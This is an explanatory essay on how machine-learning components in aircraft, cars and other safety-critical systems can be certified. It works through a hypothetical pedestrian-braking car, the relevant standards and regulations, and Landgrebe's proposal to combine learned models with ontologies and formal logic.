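# Certifying machine-learning systems for safety-critical engineering with ontologies, formal logic and testing

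## What certification asks for, and where learned systems fail to fit

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body, based on evidence it has examined, that a product meets stated requirements. Aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices can kill people when they fail, so most countries legally require some form of this evidence for their use. The usual forms were developed for machines and programs whose designers write down, step by step, what the product will do. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so there is no such description for much of the usual evidence to refer to. In 2022 Jobst Landgrebe proposed "certified AI" to solve this problem by combining statistical learning with formal logic and ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the kinds of things in a domain. Engineers could then specify, build and test the whole system like any other product.

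In aviation, a public authority decides on certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants a type certificate, which attests that a type of aircraft meets the EU's safety and environmental requirements. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the process starts from the requirements in force on the date of the application. The applicant proposes how to demonstrate compliance with each one, then does so through analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. The agency's experts review documents and witness tests in as much detail as the risk warrants. The agency allows five years for a large aircraft and may extend this period.

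The EU and the US certify cars differently. In the EU, an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant provisions, a procedure that EU law calls type-approval (EUR-Lex, 2024). In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and sell them without prior approval (ETSC, *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*). The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, runs a compliance testing programme but issues no certificates. An American car therefore never goes through certification in the sense above, though its maker still needs grounds for claiming that it complies. For European railways, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes an authority that relies on the opinion of an independent expert, who can demand more evidence. This white paper was written by a working group of engineers from Airbus, Renault,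 the French railways and other firms, within a French-Canadian research programme called DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning).

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

A hypothetical car has a camera behind its windscreen. Software searches the pictures for pedestrians and commands emergency braking when one is in the way, at any speed up to 60 km/h. The target is at most one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. These figures are invented, but products of this kind exist. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out a US rule requiring pedestrian emergency braking on all new light vehicles. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a government freeze have made it unclear whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect.

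An encounter here means one episode in which a pedestrian enters the path of the car. The system misses the pedestrian if it detects them too late for the brakes to prevent a collision. At 60 km/h a car covers almost 17 metres a second and, braking at 8 metres per second squared, needs a little over 17 metres to stop, so the system has to detect the pedestrian at least that far away. A real specification also has to limit false alarms, which this target does not. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every picture would never miss one, but it would make the car impossible to drive.

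### The classical chain of evidence

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out eight steps that most safety-critical projects go through. For the braking car, engineers first identify the hazards: the car fails to brake for a person, or it brakes hard on a clear road and the lorry behind runs into it. They estimate how likely and how bad each hazard is, choose safeguards, and write these up as safety requirements. Design and coding follow. Engineers then check that the system was built correctly (verification) and that it was the right system to build (validation). The operator or manufacturer monitors the product in service, and the documents from all these steps support the certificate.

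The severity of a failure determines the assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development evidence must be. In civil aviation, the levels run from E, the lowest, to A, the highest. Level A applies where failure would be catastrophic, and regulators allow the loss of a function such as flight control no more than once in a billion flight hours.

Traceability links the steps. A requirement for the car might read, "When the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path and the speed is at most 60 km/h, the controller shall command full braking within 100 milliseconds." Designers break this into low-level requirements for individual modules, programmers write code for each, and testers derive test cases from the requirements. An assessor can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, and any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

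Tests of this kind can show that a program does what it should, but they are poor at showing that it does nothing else. A tutorial by Hayhurst (2001) on DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard for aviation software, attributes this to programmers nearly always creating structure that the requirements do not mention. For example, a requirement to monitor a stop light may become code that reads the red lamp, or code that reports red whenever green and yellow are both off. The two versions give the same result until the signal loses power. A tester who works from the requirement does not know which version the programmer chose, so the team also measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the requirements-based tests executed. Code that no test reached may need another test, or it may be a function that the requirements do not include.

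The required coverage depends on the level. DO-178B requires statement coverage (the tests execute every statement) at levels A to C, and decision coverage (every decision comes out both true and false) at levels A and B. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, in which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. *SWE-219*, NASA's rule for its own safety-critical software, illustrates MC/DC with a line that might come from the braking car: activate the emergency brake if the sensor reading exceeds a threshold and the override switch is off. Suppose a programmer typed "or" instead of "and".

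| Reading above threshold | Override off | Correct code ("and") | Faulty code ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | brake | brake |
| yes | no | no braking | brake |
| no | yes | no braking | brake |
| no | no | no braking | no braking |

The test in the top row executes every statement, and the faulty code passes it. Adding the test in the bottom row achieves decision coverage, but the faulty code still passes. MC/DC requires the tests in the top three rows, and the faulty code fails two of them. A reviewer can check on paper that these are the right three tests.

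### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. In supervised learning, developers collect examples x₁, …, xₙ (here, pictures) and attach to each a label y, the answer they want: 1 for a pedestrian, 0 for none. A loss function L measures how far the network's output f(x) lies from the label. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss small:

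(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The search proceeds in small steps, each of which shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

A single unit illustrates this. Suppose it receives two numbers computed from a picture, 0.8 and 0.3, and has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which the usual S-shaped function turns into a score of 0.69. The picture shows a pedestrian, so the score should be closer to 1. One training step (with logarithmic loss and a step size of 0.5) changes the weights to 2.12 and −0.95 and the constant to −0.34, which raises the score to 0.74. For a real detector, the developers repeat this process with many pictures, adjusting millions of weights, then freeze the weights and install the network in the car.

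Delseny and colleagues trace the error that remains after training to three sources. The network may not be able to represent the right function, the training examples are only a sample of the world, and training may stop short of the best available weights. All three can be present even when the development team makes no mistakes.

### Where the chain breaks

The weight 2.12 does not trace to any requirement. Its value comes from one picture and one step size, and in a full-sized network thousands of pictures together determine each weight. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and described a shift from deduction to induction. Programmers used to write the rules that govern behaviour, and now training generates them from examples. The review found that no certification method for such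 software existed at the time.

Structural coverage also works poorly for neural networks. A network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and almost any input image runs all of it. Delseny and colleagues point out that code coverage therefore reaches 100 per cent almost at once and gives very little information about whether the answers are right. Covering individual weights does not help either, because the network's behaviour depends on their combined effect. Researchers have proposed counting how many units a set of tests activates strongly. This number does vary between test sets, but individual units, like individual weights, do not correspond to requirements.

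Losing coverage matters because it was the classical defence against unintended functions. The National Academies describe an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A coverage report would not have flagged this unintended function, because it involved no unexecuted code.

The problem starts with the requirement itself. Delseny and colleagues try to define "pedestrian". The dictionary definition, a person going on foot, leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" captures the intention, but the dictionary defines it as "human", and further definitions of this kind never lead to a description in pixels. In practice, whether a blurred shape at dusk counts as a pedestrian depends on how somebody labelled similar shapes. The white paper therefore treats the dataset as part of the specification and requires it to be as correct, complete and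 consistent as written requirements. The National Academies regard a set of training examples as the specification of a learned part. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible picture, so safety depends on the network behaving smoothly between the examples.

Classical engineers keep the requirement separate from the code, so a test can compare the two. When the same data serve as both the specification and the training material, a wrong label becomes a wrong requirement that the system learns to follow. Testing will miss the error if the same team labelled the test images under the same instructions, because those labels will repeat it. The National Academies suggest that a separate verification team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. That should catch one team's bad habits, but is unlikely to catch an assumption that both teams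 share.

ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers random hardware failures, which occur at rates engineers can estimate. For software, it covers only systematic faults, which people introduce and can remove. A learned component does not fit this division because it is software that has an error rate. Delseny and colleagues argue that the right response depends on how that rate compares with the risk the system may carry. If the error rate is far below the acceptable risk, existing standards suffice. If the two are of the same order, engineers have to budget for the network's errors and their own mistakes together. If the error rate is well above the acceptable risk, a more disciplined development process will not solve the problem, and something else in the system has to catch the errors.

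Assessors already approve some components that nobody can fully trace, but the ones the white paper examines differ from the pedestrian detector. Aircraft positioning systems use Kalman filters, statistical estimators that depend heavily on measured data, and a standard written for that one function prescribes how to test them. Aircraft also carry commercial processors that are close to black boxes for the people who install them. Assessors accept these partly because they have been widely used for a long time. A Kalman filter takes in a few quantities, such as position and velocity, and contains a physical model of how they change. A processor has an exactly defined instruction set, which all its users share. The pedestrian detector takes in a whole image, has no physical model of what people look like, and has no service history when it is approved.

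The National Academies' 2025 assessment is not much more favorable than the one from 2021. It finds that learned parts do not yet meet safety-critical standards. The statistics behind them give rare events little weight, and nobody can promise that such a part will work equally well throughout its operating conditions (the bounded set of situations a system is designed and approved for). In the braking-car example, suppose that one pedestrian in 20,000 uses a kind of walking frame absent from the training data. A detector that misses every one of these people adds half a miss per 10,000 encounters and can still meet its target. The National Academies therefore want developers to set and verify accuracy scenario by scenario. They also concede that nobody can check some of the underlying assumptions before deployment, above all that the training data vary in every important way that the world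 will.

### Ontologies and rules

The other half of Landgrebe's proposal consists of parts that suit the classical chain much better. An ontology for the braking car might contain these statements:

- Every pedestrian is a person.
- Every wheelchair user is a person.
- Nothing is both a person and a vehicle.

Engineers write them in a formal language, so that a reasoner, a program that derives logical consequences, can process them. Given that object 17 is a wheelchair user, the reasoner derives that object 17 is a person. If some other component has classed object 17 as a vehicle, the reasoner reports a contradiction. A logical rule adds what follows when certain conditions hold:

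∀x (Person(x) ∧ InPath(x) ∧ speed ≤ 60 km/h → Brake)

The formula means that for any object x, if x is a person, x is in the car's path and the speed is at most 60 km/h, the car must brake. Its writer had a reason for including it and can label it with the number of a requirement. Four tests give it full MC/DC coverage. One sentence also settles the argument about wheelchairs.

That sentence does not specify which patch of an image is a wheelchair user. A hybrid system, in which a learned part and a symbolic part (rules and ontology) together produce the output, always has to translate pixels into symbols such as Person(17). In the braking car, the neural network does this. If it fails to produce Person(17), the rule has nothing to apply to, the reasoner finds no contradiction, and the car drives on even though its logic is correct.

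## Finding the rules that apply and the level of risk they allow

Before they design anything, the makers of the braking car have to know which documents an assessor will apply to it. A law binds everyone it covers, but a technical standard, written by a committee of engineers, becomes binding only when an authority accepts it as a way of showing compliance or a customer puts it in a contract. Standards bodies also publish technical reports, which contain only advice. As of December 2026, most of the documents written for learned parts are drafts, proposals or voluntary standards, so engineers work largely from older rules and from what each authority will accept.

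### Aviation's draft standard

Airborne software follows DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), the successor to the DO-178B described above. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept it as a way to show that software complies, though it is not a law. Assurance level A covers catastrophic failures. Level B covers hazardous failures, which could kill or badly injure a few people on board. Level C covers major failures, which noticeably cut safety margins or give the crew much more work. Level D covers minor failures, and level E covers failures with no effect on safety.

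A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a companion standard for machine learning, which will be called ARP6983 in its American edition and ED-324 in its European one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, describes the seventh draft. The draft's central concept is the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat the constituent as a single unit for assurance. In the braking car, it would include the code that scales each camera image to a fixed size, the neural network, and the code that discards detections with low scores. Only the network is learned, but the scaling code belongs in the same unit because changing it alters the network's input and could invalidate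 earlier test results.

A constituent can contain several conventional hardware and software items or form part of one. The draft leaves the existing standards for systems, software and hardware unchanged and adds a layer between the system and its items, with objectives for requirements, data, training and verification. Engineers usually draw a development process as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) compares the American and European approaches and describes the new process as a W. Engineers produce and check the trained model in the first V, then put it on the aircraft's hardware and check it again in the second.

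The second check is necessary because the network is trained on large computers but runs on small ones aboard the aircraft. A weight of 2.12 may become 2.125 in a more compact number format, and thousands of such changes can add up. A software team that tests only its own item cannot tell whether the installed network still behaves like the trained one, so Bezzecchi and colleagues place this comparison at the level of the complete system or software.

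The first issue of the document covers only supervised learning, and developers must finish training before the system enters service. Applicants must assess the effects of a failure, and they cannot use the document if that assessment puts a learned part above level C (AL 3 or SWAL 2 in the scales for air traffic equipment on the ground). SAE International and EUROCAE say this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. They also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a stated error, so a learned part that makes some mistakes can pass if its error stays within what the system requirements allow.

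SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, still listed ED-324 as a draft in early December 2026, with a target date of 31 December. Three supporting reports, including one of worked use cases, are targeted for June 2027. A second issue will cover further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Until ED-324 is published, an applicant can plan with the draft but cannot rely on it as an accepted standard.

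### EASA's proposals

EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, without waiting for the committee. EASA's page on the proposal describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They will take effect through the regulations for each field of aviation, which a second proposal is to adapt. The regulations EASA intends to amend include those on aircrew, air traffic control licences and aerodromes. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September. EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026.

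The agency also sorts applications by how they divide the work between person and machine. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels:

- Level 0: the AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1: it assists a person who decides.
- Level 2: it cooperates with people and can decide or act automatically under their oversight.
- Level 3: it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

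These numbers are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A system that only advises the pilot can still need a high assurance level if bad advice could cause a crash. The braking car only partly fits EASA's scale. Its driver supervises it, as at Level 2, but an emergency stop from 60 km/h takes about two seconds, which leaves the driver almost no time to override it.

NPA 2025-07 addresses Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, the guidance that applicants use until the rules are finished. This issue adds Level 3 and also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Including symbolic AI brings the rules and ontologies of a hybrid system into the guidance. Consultation ran until 12 August, and in December EASA still listed it as a proposed issue.

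The concept papers call for "learning assurance", meaning planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what this involves, drawing on the two earlier issues. Applicants measure performance on data not used in training and quantify how far it could fall on new inputs. They show that small disturbances to the input do not substantially change the output. They also document the whole process so that an auditor can trace a given version of the model back to the raw data. Developers and users need different explanations. An engineer must be able to find the cause of an error, and a pilot must know how to interpret an output.

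The agency currently accepts learned parts at level C at most, not at level A or B. It does not lower a learned part's level merely because the part sits inside a larger system. The draft standard sets the same limit because regulators sit on its committee.

### The FAA works case by case

The FAA began later and has issued no detailed rules for machine learning. Its 2024 roadmap starts from the existing certification process and adds new methods only where that process clearly fails. When a project raises a new question, the applicant and the FAA agree on an acceptable means of compliance for that case and record it in an "issue paper". The roadmap separates "learned" AI, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation, and initial approvals will cover only learned AI. The first pilot case was an advisory function at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues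 consider this approach workable, though one of them works for the company that brought the case.

The FAA's main objection to the draft standard is that it concentrates on the development process rather than on the finished model used in flight. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence. Four are measurements: how closely the outputs match the expected ones, how large an error to expect in use, the statistical confidence in that estimate, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A fifth is data completeness, which requires the data to cover the whole range of valid inputs.

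Engineers can achieve completeness for a function with a few numerical inputs, but they cannot literally achieve it for a camera. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10 to the power of 24,000 possible versions. An applicant with an image detector would have to define completeness in other terms, such as weather, lighting and types of pedestrian.

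The sixth characteristic is behaviour. The FAA calls the output intended when the input lies within the operating conditions, and unintended when it lies outside them. By this definition, even a wrong output is intended behaviour if the input lies within those conditions. For example, the classifier that recognised bears by the snow behind them could misclassify an ordinary picture of a dog in winter, and only the error measurements could reveal the problem.

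A manufacturer that wants to sell in both the United States and Europe has to satisfy both the FAA and EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could make some applications too expensive to field, and recommend that both authorities recognise the joint standard once it exists. Both recognised DO-178C in the same way, but to do so again, EASA would have to accept the schedule and the FAA would have to accept the emphasis on process.

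### Three standards for cars

Engineers apply three standards to road vehicles, each for a different source of danger. One of them, ISO 26262, in its second edition since 2018, covers malfunctions of hardware and software. Another, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning dangers that arise even though every component works as designed, such as when low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. It also covers misuse that the maker could foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car brakes by itself.

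The two standards lead to different kinds of evidence. ISO 26262 gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, which is the reverse of the order in aviation. The methods become stricter as the level rises. Under ISO 21448, which has no such levels, developers set a criterion for acceptable risk, look for situations in which the function performs badly, and try to reduce both the known dangerous situations and those not yet discovered. The target of one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters is one such criterion.

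A learned component falls under both standards. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian in a wheelchair, the cause may be a mislabelled image, a gap in the data or a limit of the network itself, and it can be hard to say whether this is a fault or an insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses such cases by supplementing the two older standards with a life cycle for AI components. This includes deriving their safety requirements, managing datasets and arguing that the result is safe enough. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a form that ISO uses for subjects that are still developing.

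None of the three is a law. In the EU, the binding requirements for emergency braking come from the type-approval rules, which draw on UN Regulation No. 152. That regulation specifies how the car must perform in tests without prescribing the technology. A carmaker could comply with it and ignore ISO/PAS 8800, but would then need another way to show an authority or court, if asked, how it had controlled the risks of the machine-learning component.

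### General functional safety

Many industrial systems follow IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, which grades them by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Europe's railway software standards use the same kind of grading. For a function that acts only rarely, SIL 3 permits between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 1,000, and SIL 4 permits a tenth of that. The braking car's target is one failure in 10,000 demands, the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

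This comparison makes the detector look better than it is. Like ISO 26262, IEC 61508 applies failure rates only to hardware and prescribes development methods for software. A detector that meets its target does not qualify for SIL 3 on that basis, because the standard has no procedure for accepting a learned model's error rate as evidence.

The standard's 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence for "fault correction" in a table of software techniques, with no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. The entry covers only this narrow use, and a developer may still choose a technique that is not recommended after justifying it to the assessor. Engineers sometimes misread the entry as a ban on neural networks.

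ISO and IEC gave broader advice in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). It sorts applications by how the AI is used and by how well existing methods can deal with the technology. Class I technology fits existing safety standards. For Class II, engineers have to add methods that establish the properties they need, and for Class III no adequate set of methods is known. The braking car's detector belongs in Class II at best, and the car uses it to make automatic decisions in a safety function, the most demanding use in the scheme. In 2025 the two organisations were still drafting a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this advice into requirements.

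### How the EU AI Act reaches products

The AI Act, a general EU law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They include risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

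An AI system in a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment. Under the amended definition, a component fulfils a safety function if the maker's stated purpose for it is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds comfort does not fulfil a safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. The pedestrian detector is meant to prevent injury, and cars need type-approval in the EU, so the detector is high-risk.

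How the Act applies to a product depends on which section of an annex lists the product's own law. Products in Section A, such as medical devices, come directly under the Act, in addition to their own rules. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, including cars, trains and aircraft. For these products, the Act's requirements must be introduced through each sector's law, and the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules for that sector. The European Union says this will happen "in due course". The August 2028 deadline therefore does not apply to the maker of the braking car, and the Act sets no other date for changing the vehicle rules.

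The route is different again if the same detector is fitted to a forklift truck. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but they oblige the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. So a developer who sells one detector to a carmaker and a forklift maker will face two timetables.

A maker that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. The European Union has also drawn up codes to show which technologies the bodies that will assess such systems are competent to judge. One code covers symbolic AI and another covers machine learning on images and video, but none covers a combination, so an assessor of a hybrid medical device would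 presumably need both.

### The level for the braking car

ISO 26262 derives the ASIL from three ratings. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (injuries that may be fatal), exposure from E1 (a very rare situation) to E4 (one that occurs on almost every drive), and controllability from C1 (nearly everyone could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90 per cent could). The standard gives the results in a table, but they can also be found by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

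The ratings below are illustrative, as two teams can reasonably disagree about them.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian, driver distracted | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |
| No braking for a pedestrian, driver attentive | S3 | E2 | C1 | QM |
| Full braking on a clear road, lorry close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| No braking for a pedestrian, car has no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

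The false alarm needs a higher level than the missed pedestrian because a person steps suddenly in front of a given car a few times a year at most, while another vehicle follows it on almost every drive. In the first two rows, the level depends heavily on the driver. A team that counts on an attentive driver can argue that a car with a failed detector is no worse than a car without one. This argument does not hold for a driverless car, which has to notice every pedestrian itself, so the same network would need level D instead of level B or no level at all.

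ISO 26262 does not forbid a learned component at level D. But it highly recommends MC/DC for software at that level, and MC/DC reveals almost nothing about a neural network. A developer who relied on the network alone would have to persuade the assessor with other evidence, and neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor any other standard specifies how much is enough.

Engineers usually solve this problem by splitting the requirement. ISO 26262 allows them to divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, such as by assigning D to one and QM to the other. For example, conventional code could permit full braking only when a radar also detects an object ahead. The level D requirement to prevent false braking would then apply to the code, with the detector rated QM for that hazard.

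That arrangement makes the car more likely to miss a pedestrian. Suppose the detector misses one person in 10,000 and the radar independently misses two. If both must detect a person before the car brakes, the car will miss about three in 10,000, which is three times the target. To reduce misses, the second element must be able to trigger braking on its own, which adds another source of false alarms. The design can fairly easily avoid relying on the learned part to prevent one of these hazards, but it will probably have to rely on it partly to prevent the other.

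In aviation, this would not be left to the developer's judgement. An aircraft function whose failure could kill even a few people on board is at least level B, so a machine-learning component could not perform it alone under the draft standard or EASA's current policy.

| Document | Scope | Status in December 2026 | Highest level for a learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aircraft and air traffic systems; offline supervised learning | Draft | C |
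| EASA's NPA 2025-07 and concept paper | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposals, not yet binding | C under EASA's initial policy |
| FAA issue papers | Single projects | In use | No published limit; first case at D |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Published, voluntary | No stated limit |
| ISO 21448 | Dangerous performance without a fault | Published, voluntary | Has no levels |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Published, voluntary | No stated limit |
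| IEC 61508 | General functional safety | Published; binding only where law or contract requires it | No general limit; one AI technique not recommended from SIL 2 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice on AI in safety functions | Published, advice only | Sets no limit |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI in safety functions | In drafting as of 2025 | Not settled |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including safety components | Law; product duties from August 2028, cars and aircraft through sector law | Has no assurance levels |

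## Choosing between one learned model and a chain with logical steps

Once the makers of the braking car know which level each hazard needs, they can choose an architecture. They could train a single network to turn camera images into brake commands, or build a chain in which a network identifies what is on the road and explicit rules determine whether to brake. Landgrebe (2022) argues for the chain in *Certifiable AI*, starting from a claim about what it means to explain a network.

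### Explanation and interpretation

Landgrebe uses "explain" in a narrow sense taken from the sociologist Max Weber. To explain a system is to know what causes it to turn a given input into a given output, exactly or almost exactly. Maxwell's equations do this for electromagnetic fields with a handful of variables. To interpret a system is to offer an equation or a text that lets people experience a meaning in it. He compares this to a congregation that hears a sermon on a biblical passage and then agrees on what the passage meant. Researchers can measure how far people agree on an interpretation, but agreement does not make it a true account of the mechanism.

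By these definitions, people can interpret a large network but cannot explain it, because millions of terms interact to produce each output. Landgrebe reviews the main interpretation techniques. One fits a simple linear model around a single input and is valid only close to that input. Another draws a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to an answer, and others attach words such as "river" or "blue" to individual units. In his view, each gives a partial account that may persuade sceptics but does not hold reliably across inputs. He concludes that interpretations are useless in technical systems.

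His own evidence suggests this goes too far. One heatmap study he cites found that a network recognised horses by notes printed on the pictures. When the researchers moved the notes to pictures of cars, the network classified the cars as horses. Engineers who know about such an unintended function can fix the training data. But a heatmap cannot show that no other such function remains. An assessor needs that assurance, so the narrower claim that interpretation alone cannot support a certificate holds.

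### Requirements first, then composition

Landgrebe's alternative is to engineer AI like other technology. He argues that nobody can model exactly how an aircraft's lift works, but engineers specify and test the aircraft and restrict the conditions in which it flies. He wants written requirements for an AI system's behaviour, security, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability, a list taken loosely from the software quality standard ISO 25010. For the braking car, behaviour includes the limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters, efficiency includes the 100 milliseconds allowed for a brake command, and portability includes whether the detector still works behind a different windscreen. His list omits safety, which ISO added to the standard in 2023, so the hazards and assurance levels have to come from each industry's standards.

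The comparison with aircraft helps the case for networks more than Landgrebe allows. If testing under stated conditions is enough for an aircraft that nobody can fully explain, the lack of an explanation cannot by itself rule out a network. The more important difference is that engineers know roughly how the forces on a wing change between two tested speeds, while nobody has a comparable law for how a detector's output changes between two street scenes.

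The next step is to break the task down. Landgrebe's example is a robot that joins two small, delicate parts, a job now done by hand. Each part of the worker's action gets its own function, and the system is the composition of these functions:

ŷ = T̂₀ = T₁ ∘ f₁ ∘ … ∘ fₘ₋₁^θ ∘ Tₙ₋₁^κ ∘ fₘ ∘ Tₙ^λ

- T₀ is the human activity that the system should reproduce. The hat marks an estimate, so T̂₀ is the machine's approximation, which the equation also writes as ŷ.
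- Every other T is an operator, which takes in several numbers and returns several numbers. A network that turns pixels into a list of objects is an operator.
- Every f is a functional, which takes in several numbers and returns one, such as a distance or a score.
- The sign ∘ passes the result of one step to the next. Mathematicians usually read such chains from right to left, but here T₁ receives the system's input and acts first, and Tₙ acts last.
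- The superscripts θ, κ and λ mark steps that use prior distributions or prior knowledge.

A step can be a neural network, a differential equation, a set of rules or a theorem prover, which is a program that derives logical conclusions. Taken literally, the steps do not fit together, because a functional returns one number and the paper defines operators as taking in at least two. The equation works better as a sketch of a design in which later steps can also use earlier results directly. At 60 km/h, the braking car's chain might look like this, with invented figures:

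| Step | Task | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Find objects in the image | A person in the car's path, 20 m ahead | Learned |
| f₁ | Subtract the stopping distance from the distance to the person | 20 − 17.4 = 2.6 m to spare | Exact (physics) |
| T₂ | Order full braking if a person is in the path with less than 5 m to spare | Full braking | Exact (rule) |

Landgrebe calls the use of priors the most important feature of this design and distinguishes two kinds. A prior distribution is a probability based on experience, such as the roughly one-in-two chance that an unborn child is a girl. Prior knowledge consists of statements that are certainly true under given conditions, such as Newton's laws. The functional f₁ relies on prior knowledge, since the stopping distance is v²/2a for speed v and deceleration a.

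The figure of 17.4 metres holds only under the given conditions, which include a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 5, the car needs almost 28 metres and will hit the person. The formula is still true, but it gives the wrong stopping distance unless another component estimates the road's grip, and that estimate is uncertain.

### A chatbot for an electricity company

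The paper's worked example is a chatbot that handles requests from an electricity company's customers. Suppose a customer writes, "I hereby request a contract revocation." The early steps of the chain, some of them learned, translate the sentence into a set of logical formulas, Φ. The formulas represent, for instance, "request" as the verb and "revocation" as the thing requested.

The next step combines a theorem prover with an ontology, Γ, which holds formulas for the things customers commonly want. One of these target formulas, γ, describes any sentence in which someone requests a revocation. Other axioms supply synonyms, such as this one for the noun:

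withdrawal(x) ∨ suspension(x) ∨ revocation(x) ∨ annulment(x) ∨ abrogation(x) → reRevocation(x)

If x is any of the five words on the left, it counts as a revocation. The prover checks whether Φ ⊢ γ, meaning that γ can be derived from the translated sentence using the axioms. If it can, a rule engine carries out the request in the company's systems. The engine sends sentences that match no formula to an employee.

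This design has two advantages. An employee can read the derivation behind every cancelled contract. The chatbot can also carry out only the operations on its list, so users could not make it abusive the way they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

But this chatbot handles customer service, where mistakes are not fatal. The company can usually reverse a mistaken cancellation, and an unmatched sentence can wait for an employee, whereas a car at 60 km/h reaches a person 20 metres away in about a second. A failure to match is also easy to detect in the chatbot, because there is always a sentence to match. When a car's detector overlooks a pedestrian, its output looks the same as it would on an empty road. The example shows how such a chain works, but Landgrebe gives no figures for how often the chatbot translates sentences correctly.

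### What exact final steps guarantee

Landgrebe writes that the result "will still be deterministic, testable, and reliable" as long as the final step is exact, even if some of the earlier steps are stochastic. Later in the paper he adds that the translations into logic must also be correct. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition. Determinism, testability and reliability also need to be considered separately.

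A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A trained network with frozen weights does this, apart from small rounding differences between processors, because it applies fixed arithmetic to its input. It is "stochastic" in that developers fitted it to a sample of data and its scores represent probabilities. Some learned components, often including language models, draw random numbers when they run. If one of these translated the customer's sentence, it might produce different formulas on different runs, and the exact steps after it would then take different actions. An exact final step is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make a system deterministic.

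Determinism also doesn't guarantee correctness. Under the synonym axiom above, "suspension" counts as a revocation. If a customer going abroad for three months asks to suspend the contract, the company could cancel it instead. The prover's deduction would be valid, but the same mistake would recur for every such customer.

The exact steps can be tested, as the four tests of the braking rule showed. But those tests start from symbols such as Person(17), so they don't measure how often the network produces the correct symbols.

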